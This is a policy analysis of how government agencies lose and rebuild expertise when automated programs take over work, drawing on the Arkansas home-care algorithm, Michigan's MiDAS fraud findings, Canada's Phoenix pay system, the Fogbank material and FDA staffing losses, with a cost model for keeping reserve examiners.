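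Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Planning the shortest route past 40 factories is hard, but anyone with a map can confirm that a proposed route reaches all 40, though not that it is the shortest. Some checks on legal work are equally simple. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) describes Insight, a Social Security Administration program that reads draft disability decisions and flags errors such as citations of regulations that do not exist. A reviewer needs no medical knowledge to spot such a citation, but does need it to judge whether the draft is right about a claimant's spine.

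Appeals can reveal errors that the agency's own staff would miss, but only some of them. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1,000 claims and wrongly grants another 1,000. If a fifth of the people wrongly refused appeal, and three-quarters of those win, the agency learns of 150 mistakes out of 2,000. All 150 are refusals, because people whose claims were wrongly granted have no reason to appeal.

A second program can check the first. Suppose each decides the same 100,000 claims and gets 5,000 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 250 claims, so comparing their answers exposes about 4,750 of the first program's errors. If they learned from the same old decisions and share 4,000 mistakes, the comparison exposes only 1,000. A disagreement also does not show which program is right. If the mistakes are unrelated, someone who knows how to decide a claim would have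 to read about 9,500 files to find out. Test cases also require someone who knows the right answers and can revise them when the law or medicine changes.

Finding the cause of an error mostly requires knowledge of the program. A tester with no nursing skill can enter the same patient twice, with and without diabetes, and see whether the result changes. However, a nurse is more likely to think of making that comparison.

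An agency with the authority to switch off a program needs no skill to do so, but someone must then decide the new claims that keep arriving. An agency that has lost its examiners may therefore notice and fully understand a serious error, yet keep the program running because it has no other way to do the work.

Errors that look like ordinary decisions are the hardest to notice without the old skill. An allowance of 32 hours of help a week looks plausible, and only someone who knows what a person with cerebral palsy needs each day can tell that it is too low. The results of many agency decisions appear years later or never, and in those cases only that kind of knowledge can expose a mistake.

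### Arkansas's home-care hours

For about 17 years, nurses at Arkansas's Department of Human Services used their professional judgment to decide how much paid help disabled people needed at home. *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (John Dan Kemp, 2017), an opinion of the state's supreme court, describes the program that replaced their judgment in 2016. The program used the answers to a 286-question assessment to put each person into one of 23 groups, and the department had set a fixed number of weekly hours for each group, from 6 to 81. Nurses still carried out the assessments, but they could no longer move anyone to a different group. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

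The department's own review in May 2016 found that 47% of the people in the scheme had lost hours and 43% had gained them. That 47% was about 4,000 people, according to *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued. Some cuts were certainly mistakes. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Not every cut was a mistake, though. The department argued that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, but recipients replied that there was no evidence of this.

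The director of the division that ran the scheme and senior members of his staff testified that they knew of no one in the department who could explain the program. The department also admitted that it had lost the data it had used to set each group's hours. Brant Fries, who designed the grouping method, understood that part of the calculation, but he had not set Arkansas's hours or written the vendor's software. He did not think the complexity mattered. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said in IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, adding that people would at some point have to trust the experts. He also said that he advises governments to phase in such changes, and that Arkansas had ignored him.

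The vendor's omissions were discovered only during litigation. Legal Aid's clients could compare the program's hours with the number a nurse had thought they needed. A person who first applies ten years after nurses stopped setting hours will have no earlier figure to use.

The courts ruled against the department for failing to give proper notice, not because the program's results were wrong. In November 2016 a federal judge found that the department had not given one recipient, Ethel Jacobs, proper notice, but rejected her claim that it lacked ascertainable standards, according to the judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*. In May 2018 a state judge barred the program across Arkansas because the department's public notice had not described the change in method, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court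 Ordered Information*. A judge can enforce a duty to give notice without knowing anything about home care or algorithms, but a department can meet that duty by properly announcing a bad program. The department tried to do so quickly with an emergency rule. The state judge held it in contempt over the rule, but the state's supreme court reversed that finding in 2019, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

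A federal Medicaid official ruled out the obvious correction, which was to let the nurses decide again, as they had only two or three years earlier. She wrote in an email that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted in *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. In 2019 the state introduced another tool. According to the plaintiffs in *Elder v. Putnam*, a nurse employed by Optum, a company, now asks the questions, an algorithm places people in tiers, and the department then allocates their services.

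In Arkansas, the nurses still had their skills, and they were best placed to notice a wrong figure because they collected the answers in the patient's home. But the department had taken away their power to act on what they noticed. Lost expertise therefore did not cause the failure, and nothing in the court records points to staff cuts as the cause either.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment program, MiDAS, was far easier to understand. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The program looked for mismatches between the wages employers reported and what claimants had said when they collected benefits. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the claimant failed to reply within 10 or 14 days, or ticked certain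 answers, it made a finding of deliberate fraud, even if the claimant had said the error was unintentional. It could not judge intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) explains that the program also created mismatches of its own by averaging a person's earnings over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported earning nothing. The program would have assigned about $462 to every week and treated those reports as false.

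Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave the lawsuit its name, did not answer a questionnaire that the program had posted to her online account. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

Several people could explain the program, because the agency had written its rules and contractors had merely coded them. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounted the testimony of Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency and later headed its policy unit. He said he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that the director had not heeded him. The agency's consultants had also recommended that the program only propose decisions, for an examiner to review. (The same consultants urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to accuse claimants of fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. That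 hesitation was probably worth keeping.)

Claimants complained first, making hundreds of calls to a legal services organisation. Judges who heard their appeals complained too, and one wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". In August 2015 the agency's director switched off the automatic fraud decisions after her staff told her the program was finding fraud too often. When a federal official warned her the next month that the law required a full investigation of each case, she replied that the agency's staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

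The agency and the US Department of Labor reviewed 22,427 of the program's findings and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The computer had handled those cases alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). Staff had played some part in about 28,000 others. Partway through reviewing these, the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had checked, by its own figures in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The full review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. The agency overturned nearly 70% of the cases and refunded $20.8 million (MIRS News Service, *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, 2017). Other accounts, including Calo and Citron's, give lower totals, partly because some count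 people and others count cases.

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but this is weak evidence that their involvement reduced errors, because the two batches may have contained different kinds of case. Even with staff involved, nearly half the findings were wrong. The court's description of the process suggests why. Staff who decided a fraud case could use the same rules as the program, and would then repeat its mistakes.

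Poor design was mainly to blame in Michigan. The program treated silence as proof of fraud, and an examiner with 30 years' experience who followed the same rule would also have accused innocent people. Staff cuts made things worse. Gilman reports that the agency laid off a third of its staff when it adopted the program, including nearly all its fraud investigators, and that it left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered. Lost expertise again explains little, since staff recognised the problem within two years and the agency could still find people to judge tens of thousands of old cases.

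Correcting the program has been harder than switching part of it off. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledged that an ageing system and dependence on its vendor had hampered its ability to make changes. A later state audit, reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found that because the agency had programmed the software incorrectly, it had set penalties too low about half the time and may have missed the chance to charge another $840 million. Claimants had no reason to appeal against penalties that were too low, so finding this error required an audit.

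Arkansas and Michigan are therefore poor evidence for Cuéllar's claim about erosion, but they do provide good evidence that agencies can supervise programs badly even when the relevant skill is still readily available. Both failures were also unusually easy to notice. Thousands of people in Arkansas lost hours within months, and suspected fraud in Michigan rose fivefold in a year. A program that slowly grew less accurate, in an agency whose last examiner had retired long before, would not cause such a sudden change.

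### People who review a program's output

After a program fails, governments usually promise that a person will review its output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they are misguided, because the evidence suggested that people cannot do the review the policies require. Reviewers often defer to a program when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. Green thought the policies could even do harm, because they make a flawed program look safe enough to adopt and let the agency and vendor blame the reviewer when it fails. He would require an agency to show, before using a program, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of review. The agency would then have to justify its plan to the public.

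Bell likewise doubted that letting officials override a program would give better results than following it, and pointed out that they could count the same factor twice. For example, an examiner might adjust a result in a claimant's favour because the claimant is 63, when the program has already given full weight to age. Experienced examiners can make this mistake as easily as new ones, because avoiding it requires knowledge of the program. Bell also expected agency leaders to find data specialists harder to manage than the officials they replaced.

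The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues was no more encouraging than their first, in which people on average improved on an AI's results only where they were better than the AI at the task. If that pattern holds in agencies, a reviewer who has lost the skill is likely to make decisions less accurate, and the agency would do better to spend the reviewer's salary on testing the program.

Agencies also tend to review programs at the wrong time. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials at six German agencies about how they oversee digital projects. Specialist units, such as those for data protection and security, could veto a project, but they got involved only at particular moments, such as its launch or the addition of a feature. After approval, the agencies generally did not treat oversight as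 a continuing task. This approach suits AI agents much less than programs that rarely change, because agents carry out long tasks across several departments and may take many consequential steps between approvals.

Schmitz and colleagues concluded that a separate technical unit could handle some testing and occasional audits, but that evaluating an agent's work requires both subject knowledge and technical understanding. They would therefore make the staff who use an agent partly responsible for overseeing it. Their interviewees said those staff were already overworked and had few digital skills. The sample was small and unrepresentative, with six people who had all taken the lead researcher's course, but their account makes it harder to believe that an agency could replace its examiners with a handful of testers.

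A reviewer's incentives may matter as much as skill. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used an AI tool called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations for possible repeal. Staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with its recommendations, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*. Michigan's consultants had similarly proposed that a manager approve any decision that departed from the program's, and Veterans Affairs sent its raters' overrides to a supervisor. Such rules make disagreeing with the program more work than agreeing, which further encourages automation complacency among busy officials.

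An agency could test its reviewers fairly cheaply by slipping 50 deliberately wrong recommendations into a month's files and counting how many they catch. If they catch 10, the agency knows that they miss about four-fifths of errors like those. But the errors have to look plausible, so the agency needs people who know the work well to invent them.

### What federal law requires

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued a memo setting minimum practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI. Agencies must test a program before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight, and give people harmed by its decisions a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the program, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. On paper, the memo covers all the parts of supervision.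 But the required training covers interpreting the AI's output and managing its risks, so an official could complete it without learning to do the task unaided.

Agencies also want to use AI to write regulations, which bind everyone and not just one claimant. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, a large language model (summarised in Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). Officials believed the model could do 80% to 90% of the work, and the department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good. Some staff feared that their jobs would be reduced to proofreading. The department writes rules to prevent plane crashes and pipeline explosions,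 and a proofreader may not notice that a safety margin is too small.

Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency would break the law if it simply approved what a language model wrote. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside "arbitrary" and "capricious" decisions, and they have long required an agency that relies on a mathematical model to explain the model's assumptions and methods and to defend them if challenged. Language models sometimes invent facts, agree too readily with users and lose track of long documents. Ascher and Lewis therefore consider it arbitrary for an agency to approve a model's output without explaining how it chose the model, what it asked for, how it checked the answers and why it trusts them.

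Ascher and Lewis add that the Act requires agencies to consider the evidence and the public's comments before they decide. DOGE's plan for repealing regulations allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal and a hundredth of a second for each comment, which is hardly enough time to consider them. A federal appeals court has also insisted that responsibility for a policy decision remain "with the agency rather than the computer".

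Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. Their point about explanation is stronger, because it extends what courts already demand of older models. But it would weaken as models improved, since an agency with a very reliable model and thorough tests could give a good explanation. The argument that people must do the reasoning themselves would still hold if models improved, but courts have yet to test it. An agency could reply that officials have always signed rules that their staff wrote, and that it has never mattered in law how closely they read them.

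### Cuéllar's remedies and the courts' reluctance

In the *Morgan* litigation, over the rates that market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court declined to "probe the mental processes" of the Secretary of Agriculture, provided he had given the hearing the law required. Courts have since presumed that officials do their jobs properly, and have seldom asked who really made a decision. Cuéllar, in his last essay for The Regulatory Review, suggested that judges might need to relax this presumption for decisions made with computers. Judges would check that officials had clearly recognised the risks of relying on techniques too complex for them to fully understand, and the law would hold particular people responsible.

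He also wanted courts to compare the reasons an agency gives with the method it actually uses. In his example, the government justifies freezing the assets of groups that meet a statutory threshold of suspicion, while its algorithm keeps redefining that threshold as new information arrives. The stated reason might be lawful but describe a different decision from the one the agency made. He proposed that agencies themselves plan years ahead, consult scholars and the public, experiment with ways of keeping people involved, and draw on lawyers and policymakers who understand what AI can and cannot do.

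Courts have practical reasons to be cautious about letting claimants question officials on how carefully they read a program's output. If every claimant could do so, agencies would spend much of their time giving evidence, and officials can learn to recite that they considered the risks. Cuéllar conceded that his approach raised hard questions about how much litigants could demand to see. But The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to treat programs differently. Courts look at an agency's procedures instead of its officials' thoughts partly because they have no alternative when people decide, and because other safeguards, such as oaths of office and whistleblower protection, encourage officials to be candid. Those safeguards do not apply to AI, and an agency can choose not to use it.

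Courts can sometimes tell whether a person took part in a decision without asking what anyone was thinking. In the Michigan case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs. But the computer's log labelled each step "batch", meaning an automatic change, and showed the cases going from pending to closed within several seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Judges could routinely ask for such logs, which would reveal when an agency had no reviewer, but not when a reviewer opened every file, spent the required 12 minutes on it and no longer knew what to look for.

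## What it costs to rebuild lost expertise, and to keep it

An agency whose reviewers no longer know what to look for can retrain them or hire others. Cuéllar predicted that this would be expensive but gave no figures. Hardly any figures exist for expertise lost to a computer program, so the best guide to the cost is the experience of agencies that lost experts mainly through staff cuts, relocation or retirement.

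### Where the money goes

Recruiting takes time as well as money, because an agency has to advertise, vet candidates and compete with private employers. The agency then pays the recruits while they learn, and the experts who teach them decide fewer cases. Meanwhile the public faces delays and mistakes. The agency usually also has to run its old and new methods together for a while, so that it can compare their results and return to the old method if the new one fails.

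In an invented example, an agency that has relied on a program for years wants to have 100 examiners again, each costing $300,000 a year in pay and overheads. Recruiting them costs $50,000 each, or $5 million. Two years of training costs $60 million in pay and overheads. Twenty retired examiners return at half time to teach, which costs $6 million, and keeping the program running for those two years costs $19 million. The total is $90 million, two-thirds of it for people who are still learning. This excludes the harm from late or wrong decisions during those two years, which falls mostly on claimants and never appears in the agency's accounts.

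Extra money will not always speed up rebuilding, because recruits need teachers. If each expert can train two people at a time and training takes two years, an agency with ten experts will have 30 after two years and 90 after four. An agency that starts with two will have 18 after four years and will take eight years to pass 90. Outside help can ease the shortage of teachers, as it did for the Finnish accountants.

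### Canada's pay advisers

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees, and expected to save C$70 million a year. Under the old system, about 2,000 pay advisers entered changes in people's pay, answered questions and corrected errors. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the government eliminated about 1,200 adviser posts, in 46 departments, by early 2016. It replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It expected Phoenix, new pay software that IBM helped to build, to let the 460 advisers do the work of the 1,200.

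Phoenix went live in two waves, in February and April 2016. That April about 30% of employees had an error in their pay, and a year later 51% did. By June 2017 the government owed 51,000 people a total of C$228 million and had overpaid another 59,000 by a total of C$295 million. Outstanding pay requests at Miramichi had risen from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500, and nearly 49,000 employees had been waiting for more than a year.

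Bad software caused much of this. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that IBM put the cost at C$274 million when the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the one that handled retroactive pay, rather than ask for more money. They later cancelled the only pilot. Gartner, a consulting firm, recommended starting with a few departments and running the old system in parallel, but the executives did not consider its report before the launch. Pay advisers, however experienced, then could not use parts of Phoenix for about half of their working days, because entering certain data while it was calculating pay caused errors.

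But the loss of experienced advisers was already doing harm before Phoenix was launched. Many of them did not move to Miramichi, so the centre there relied heavily on newcomers. Advisers had previously handled an average of 184 employees' files each. In July 2015, still using the old software, those at Miramichi could handle only about 150. The Auditor General of Canada attributed this largely to a lack of training and experience. The department in charge had expected 200, rising to 400 with Phoenix. Outstanding requests at the centre more than doubled in the year before the launch, partly because departments were transferring files to it.

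These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall came from inexperience and how much from job cuts. The 460 advisers had to take on 184,000 files. They could have handled about 84,600 at 184 each, but only 69,000 at 150 each, which would have left them 115,000 short if Phoenix had neither helped nor hindered them. Inexperience would account for about 15,600 of those files, or one in seven. The rest of the shortfall came from cutting posts in the belief that software would more than double what each adviser could do. The calculation probably understates the value of experience, since veterans would have been quicker to spot and correct Phoenix's errors. Even so, the number of advisers seems to have mattered more than how much the remaining ones knew.

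A better test would use the 55 departments that adopted Phoenix but kept their own advisers, about 800 people. The auditors examined two of these departments and five that relied on Miramichi, and all seven had serious difficulty supplying accurate pay information on time. This suggests that the software and the new procedures were a cause. But nobody had finished counting outstanding requests in the 55 departments when the audit ended, so the audit cannot show how much keeping the advisers helped.

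The department took four months to recognise it had a serious problem. It opened temporary pay offices with extra advisers, and in spring 2017 it began hiring more advisers at Miramichi and training staff in other departments to do pay work. Advisers told the auditors they had too little training and that Phoenix often rejected their entries for reasons they could not discover. The department did not understand the program well either. It had decided it needed to analyse all of Phoenix's roughly 200 custom-built components to find the sources of error, but had analysed only six by June 2017.

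Ten years after launching its Phoenix pay system, Canada is still fixing the problems. The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* counted a backlog of 233,653 transactions at the end of September 2025, two-thirds of them more than a year old. The backlog had peaked at 447,080 sometime after April 2023. In March 2026 Alex Benay, a senior pay official who was leaving the job, said the queue and the number of old cases were the lowest ever, the radio station GX94 (2026) reported. An official has put the cost of fixing Phoenix's problems at C$5.1 billion, according to a headline from another station, CJME. That is about 73 times the annual savings the government had expected. A preliminary estimate puts the cost of the replacement, Dayforce, at more than C$4.2 billion, excluding some of the departments' own costs. In January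 2026 the government shortened the changeover by about three years, partly to avoid the expense of running two pay systems at once.

Phoenix would have failed badly even with 460 veterans at Miramichi, so C$5.1 billion should not be treated as the cost of lost expertise. The government lost the advisers' skills by letting them go before it had a program that worked, not because the advisers came to rely on Phoenix. Karanicolas feared American agencies were doing much the same in 2025. The case does support Cuéllar on one point, that an agency can find it very hard to go back. By the time the department understood its mistake, it had closed the old arrangement and had to train new advisers on faulty software while the queue grew.

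### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Lost knowledge is easier to isolate in the case of Fogbank, a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it in the early 1990s and later dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a program to refurbish one type, the W76, and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the makers had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

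NNSA built a new plant and reconstructed the process from old records. The new Fogbank was purer than the original, so it did not work as intended. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that an impurity in the original was essential, so NNSA had to change the process to restore it. Apparently nobody had recorded that the impurity mattered.

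Production problems delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year and added $69 million to the program's cost. NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the problems and $23 million on developing a substitute. The other $24 million, more than a third of the total, kept the assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice. The technicians had not lost their skills, but they had nothing to assemble while they waited for people who had. The $69 million does not include what NNSA had always planned to spend on the new plant.

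GAO put most of the blame on management. NNSA had known from the start that Fogbank was one of its greatest risks, and had allowed two years to relearn the process in the new plant, but it opened the plant a year late. It had also interrupted work at a small pilot plant to pay for other warheads. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again", yet in 2000 it set aside an easier substitute partly because it had made Fogbank before. It returned to the substitute in 2007, when better computer simulations gave it more confidence that another material would work. Computer simulations can therefore reduce the need to rebuild a lost skill.

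The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints a reply in which NNSA denied losing the recipe but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made the work harder. This is largely compatible with the account NNSA disputed, because it had enough records to reconstruct a process but lacked the people who might have noticed early on that the result was wrong.

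### Refilling posts at the FDA

The FDA's recent losses came from layoffs and early retirements, not automation, but they show how quickly an agency can replace experts when it needs to. In April 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 10,000 posts, including about 3,500 at the FDA, according to *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025). Two FDA centers review medicines, one for drugs and one for biological products such as vaccines. The FDA's *Net Hiring Data* gives these figures for them by fiscal year (October to September).

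| Center and period | Staff at start | Hired | Left | Staff at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, fiscal 2024 | 5,785 | 546 | 287 | 6,044 |
| Drugs, fiscal 2025 | 6,044 | 126 | 1,219 | 4,951 |
| Drugs, July–September 2025 only | 5,691 | 6 | 746 | 4,951 |
| Drugs, October–December 2025 | 4,951 | 46 | 109 | 4,888 |
| Biologics, fiscal 2024 | 1,268 | 177 | 72 | 1,373 |
| Biologics, fiscal 2025 | 1,373 | 101 | 325 | 1,149 |
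| Biologics, July–September 2025 only | 1,339 | 4 | 194 | 1,149 |
| Biologics, October–December 2025 | 1,149 | 9 | 36 | 1,122 |

By the FDA's count, the two centers together lost 1,544 people in fiscal 2025 and hired 227, so they ended the year with almost 18% fewer staff. Press reports have got some of these numbers wrong. BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA* gives 325 departures and 101 hires at the biologics center for July to September 2025, but those are the totals for the whole year. Eglovitch has the annual net losses right, but puts the biologics center's staff at the end of the year at 1,339, which was the figure three months earlier.

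Hiring nearly stopped just as the losses peaked. Fees from drug companies pay for some of the FDA's posts, and the agency publishes a yearly goal for filling them. The FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates* shows that under the main fee program the agency aimed to fill 44 posts in fiscal 2025 and filled 17, none in the last six months of that fiscal year. The goal for fiscal 2026 was 15, and the agency had filled none by the end of December 2025. These posts are only a small part of all hiring, and some of the people counted as hires already worked at the FDA and changed jobs.

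Hiring at the drug center picked up between January and March 2026, but departures still exceeded it (Pink Sheet, *US FDA’s CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*). In November the FDA as a whole had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026). Unsettled leadership has probably made staffing harder. Reuters described an agency shaken by staff losses and low morale (*US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts*, 2026). In December the health department named another acting commissioner after the previous one resigned (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026).

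At the end of 2025, the two FDA centers together had 1,407 fewer staff than in October 2024. In fiscal 2023 and 2024 their combined staff grew by about 350 people a year, and at that rate they would need about four years to return to the old number. The new staff would then need further years to learn what the people who left knew.

Signs of harm are so far mixed. Steven Grossman, a consultant who writes about the FDA, told Eglovitch that the remaining staff would have to become 20% more productive to do the same work, which would take several years if it was possible at all. Bilodeau reported that drug developers were finding the agency harder to deal with. Yet The FDA Group, a consultancy, reported in its newsletter piece *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* that review times held steady in 2025, though the agency now had much less margin for error.

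The steady review times are good evidence against an immediate collapse, but weaker evidence that the agency could spare the people who left. A review takes months, so some of those people had already worked on applications that the FDA decided in 2025. The remaining staff may also have met their deadlines by putting off other work, such as training. Review times also do not measure quality. A reviewer who misses a rare side effect can still finish on time, and the mistake may take years to emerge. An agency can apparently lose almost a fifth of its reviewing staff without an obvious change in review times, the figure its critics watch most closely, which makes such losses easy to repeat.

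### Keeping a reserve

An agency that relies on a program could keep a few experts in reserve instead of planning to rebuild its expertise. In the invented example above, rebuilding would cost $90 million. If a reserve of 20 examiners costs $6 million a year and the agency has a 5% chance each year of needing to rebuild, the expected cost of rebuilding is $4.5 million a year (5% of $90 million). That is less than the reserve costs, so an official who looks only at the agency's budget would let the experts go.

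The answer can change once the sum includes the harm that the public suffers during rebuilding. If *K* is the yearly cost of the reserve, *R* the cost of rebuilding, *H* the harm and *p* the yearly chance, the reserve pays for itself when

*p* × (*R* + *H*) > *K*, which is the same as *H* > *K*/*p* − *R*

At a 5% chance, *K*/*p* is $120 million, so the reserve is worth keeping if the harm exceeds $30 million. At a 1% chance, *K*/*p* is $600 million, and the harm would have to exceed $510 million. If the chance is above about 6.7%, the reserve is worth keeping even if rebuilding harms nobody.

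A harm of $30 million is not much for a large agency. Michigan's unemployment agency refunded $20.8 million to people it had wrongly accused, and the refunds did not make up for the years they went without the money. A harm of $510 million is much harder to reach. So the decision depends largely on whether the yearly chance is nearer 5% or 1%, and no agency has enough experience of failed programs to know which.

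The calculation also assumes that the reserve removes the need to rebuild, but 20 examiners cannot do the work of 100. If they only halved the cost of rebuilding and the harm, by training recruits and handling the most urgent cases, the harm at a 5% chance would have to exceed $150 million, not $30 million, for the reserve to be worth its cost. But reserve staff can also be useful every year by testing the program, writing the specification for its successor and telling the agency when a vendor is overcharging. If that work is worth $2 million a year, the reserve's net cost is $4 million a year, and at a 5% chance it is worth that cost even without counting any harm.

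Keeping experts may also change the chance of failure, because people who know the work can catch a fault before it becomes a disaster. Better programs could lower that chance too, since an agency whose program fails may be able to buy another instead of going back to people. Rebuilding would cost more than $90 million if other agencies had also dismissed their examiners, leaving nobody to hire. Finally, in this calculation a small chance of great harm counts the same as a steady small expense. Most households don't treat the two as equal when they consider fire insurance, and an agency that decides whether disabled people get care has good reason not to either.

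### Ways to stay in practice

A reserve is worth paying for only if its members can still do the job. There is little evidence on how agencies can ensure this, so the case for most possible measures relies on reasoning from what happened elsewhere.

An agency could have examiners decide a fixed share of its cases by hand. If it receives 100,000 claims a year, setting aside one in ten would be enough to keep 20 examiners in practice at 500 claims each. It should choose the claims at random so that examiners keep seeing ordinary ones. If the Polish colonoscopy results are a guide, however, practice on only some cases may not be enough to maintain their skills. Claimants might also object to chance determining whether a person or a program judges them.

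In blind double review, an examiner and the program each decide the same claim without seeing the other's answer, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. The examiner cannot defer to the program, and learns something whenever the two differ. If they disagree on a tenth of 10,000 claims, the seniors have 1,000 to settle, which is work for about two more people. This seems to me the wrong place to save money, because the same work keeps examiners in practice, trains them and tests the program. The review would fail if examiners came to believe that the program's answer always won, so the senior colleague should not know which answer is the program's.

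Neither measure brings in newcomers. If the 20 examiners stay for ten years on average, the agency must replace two a year. Training takes two years, so the agency needs about four trainees at any time, which costs $1.2 million a year. These posts are easy to cut because their benefit comes years later. The FDA's experience suggests that a published hiring goal and a separate source of money do not protect them. Succession plans have similar limits. FDA's *PDUFA/BsUFA Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025) describes planning to soften the effect of senior leaders leaving, but its data end in January 2025, before the largest losses. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now preserves weapons knowledge in archives and passes it on through training. Doing both is sensible, because the written record of Fogbank was of little use without people who had made it.

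A legal rule could require an agency to employ people who can do the work it has given to a program. The refurbishment of another nuclear weapon, the B61 bomb, offers a loose precedent. The Air Force officer responsible for checking NNSA's work lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so, and did not alert the Air Force to serious concerns about the testing. GAO recommended that the armed services ensure such officers have the necessary expertise, and the Defense Department agreed. Competence is hard to prove, and an agency could satisfy a loosely worded rule with a certificate from a short course. The rule should therefore require staff to decide a sample of real cases unaided, with outsiders marking the results.

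Agencies also need a plan for retiring a program. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that switching off an AI system does not restore the organisation that existed before it. Staff may have lost skills, which Frimpong calls "capability debris", and records and routines may still reflect the program's judgments. The evidence for lost skills is thin because it comes mainly from Bainbridge and the Finnish accountants. Frimpong's own main example, a Dutch program that helped wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, shows lasting harm to the families and to trust in government, but not that officials lost expertise.

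The proposed remedy is a checklist that an outsider can audit. The organisation would preserve a record of the decisions the program influenced, investigate what went wrong, repair the harm, let people contest decisions and name someone who remains responsible. Frimpong expects organisations to adopt it only if regulators or purchasing rules force them to. That seems right, because an agency gains little by documenting its own failure. If the agency must keep deciding claims in the meantime, the plan should also name the people who will do the work and show that they have practised it recently. Phoenix's managers finished their contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch, and in all but one of its scenarios Phoenix kept running while they fixed the problem.

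## Drug approval as genetic medicine advances

Ten years ago, Cuéllar forecast that programs would analyse more of the evidence for specialised drugs. That forecast can now be checked against events, though with some care, because much of the relevant computing happens inside drug companies and the FDA's reviewers often see only its results.

### How the FDA reviews a drug

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory and animal results. It may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Trials usually run in three phases, growing from a few volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients, and then the company applies for approval. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete. For most new drugs it aims to decide within ten months after that, or six if the drug could significantly improve on existing treatments.

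Specialists each review part of the application. Chemists check whether the company can make the drug to the same standard every time, and what impurities it contains. Toxicologists look in cell and animal studies for signs that the drug might cause cancer or damage organs. Clinical pharmacologists study how the body absorbs and removes the drug, and which dose suits which patients. Statisticians recalculate the trial results from individual patients' records, which few other countries' regulators do routinely. A medical reviewer, usually a doctor, weighs the benefits against the harms, and inspectors visit factories and trial sites. A senior official reads the team's reviews and signs the decision, occasionally against the team's advice.

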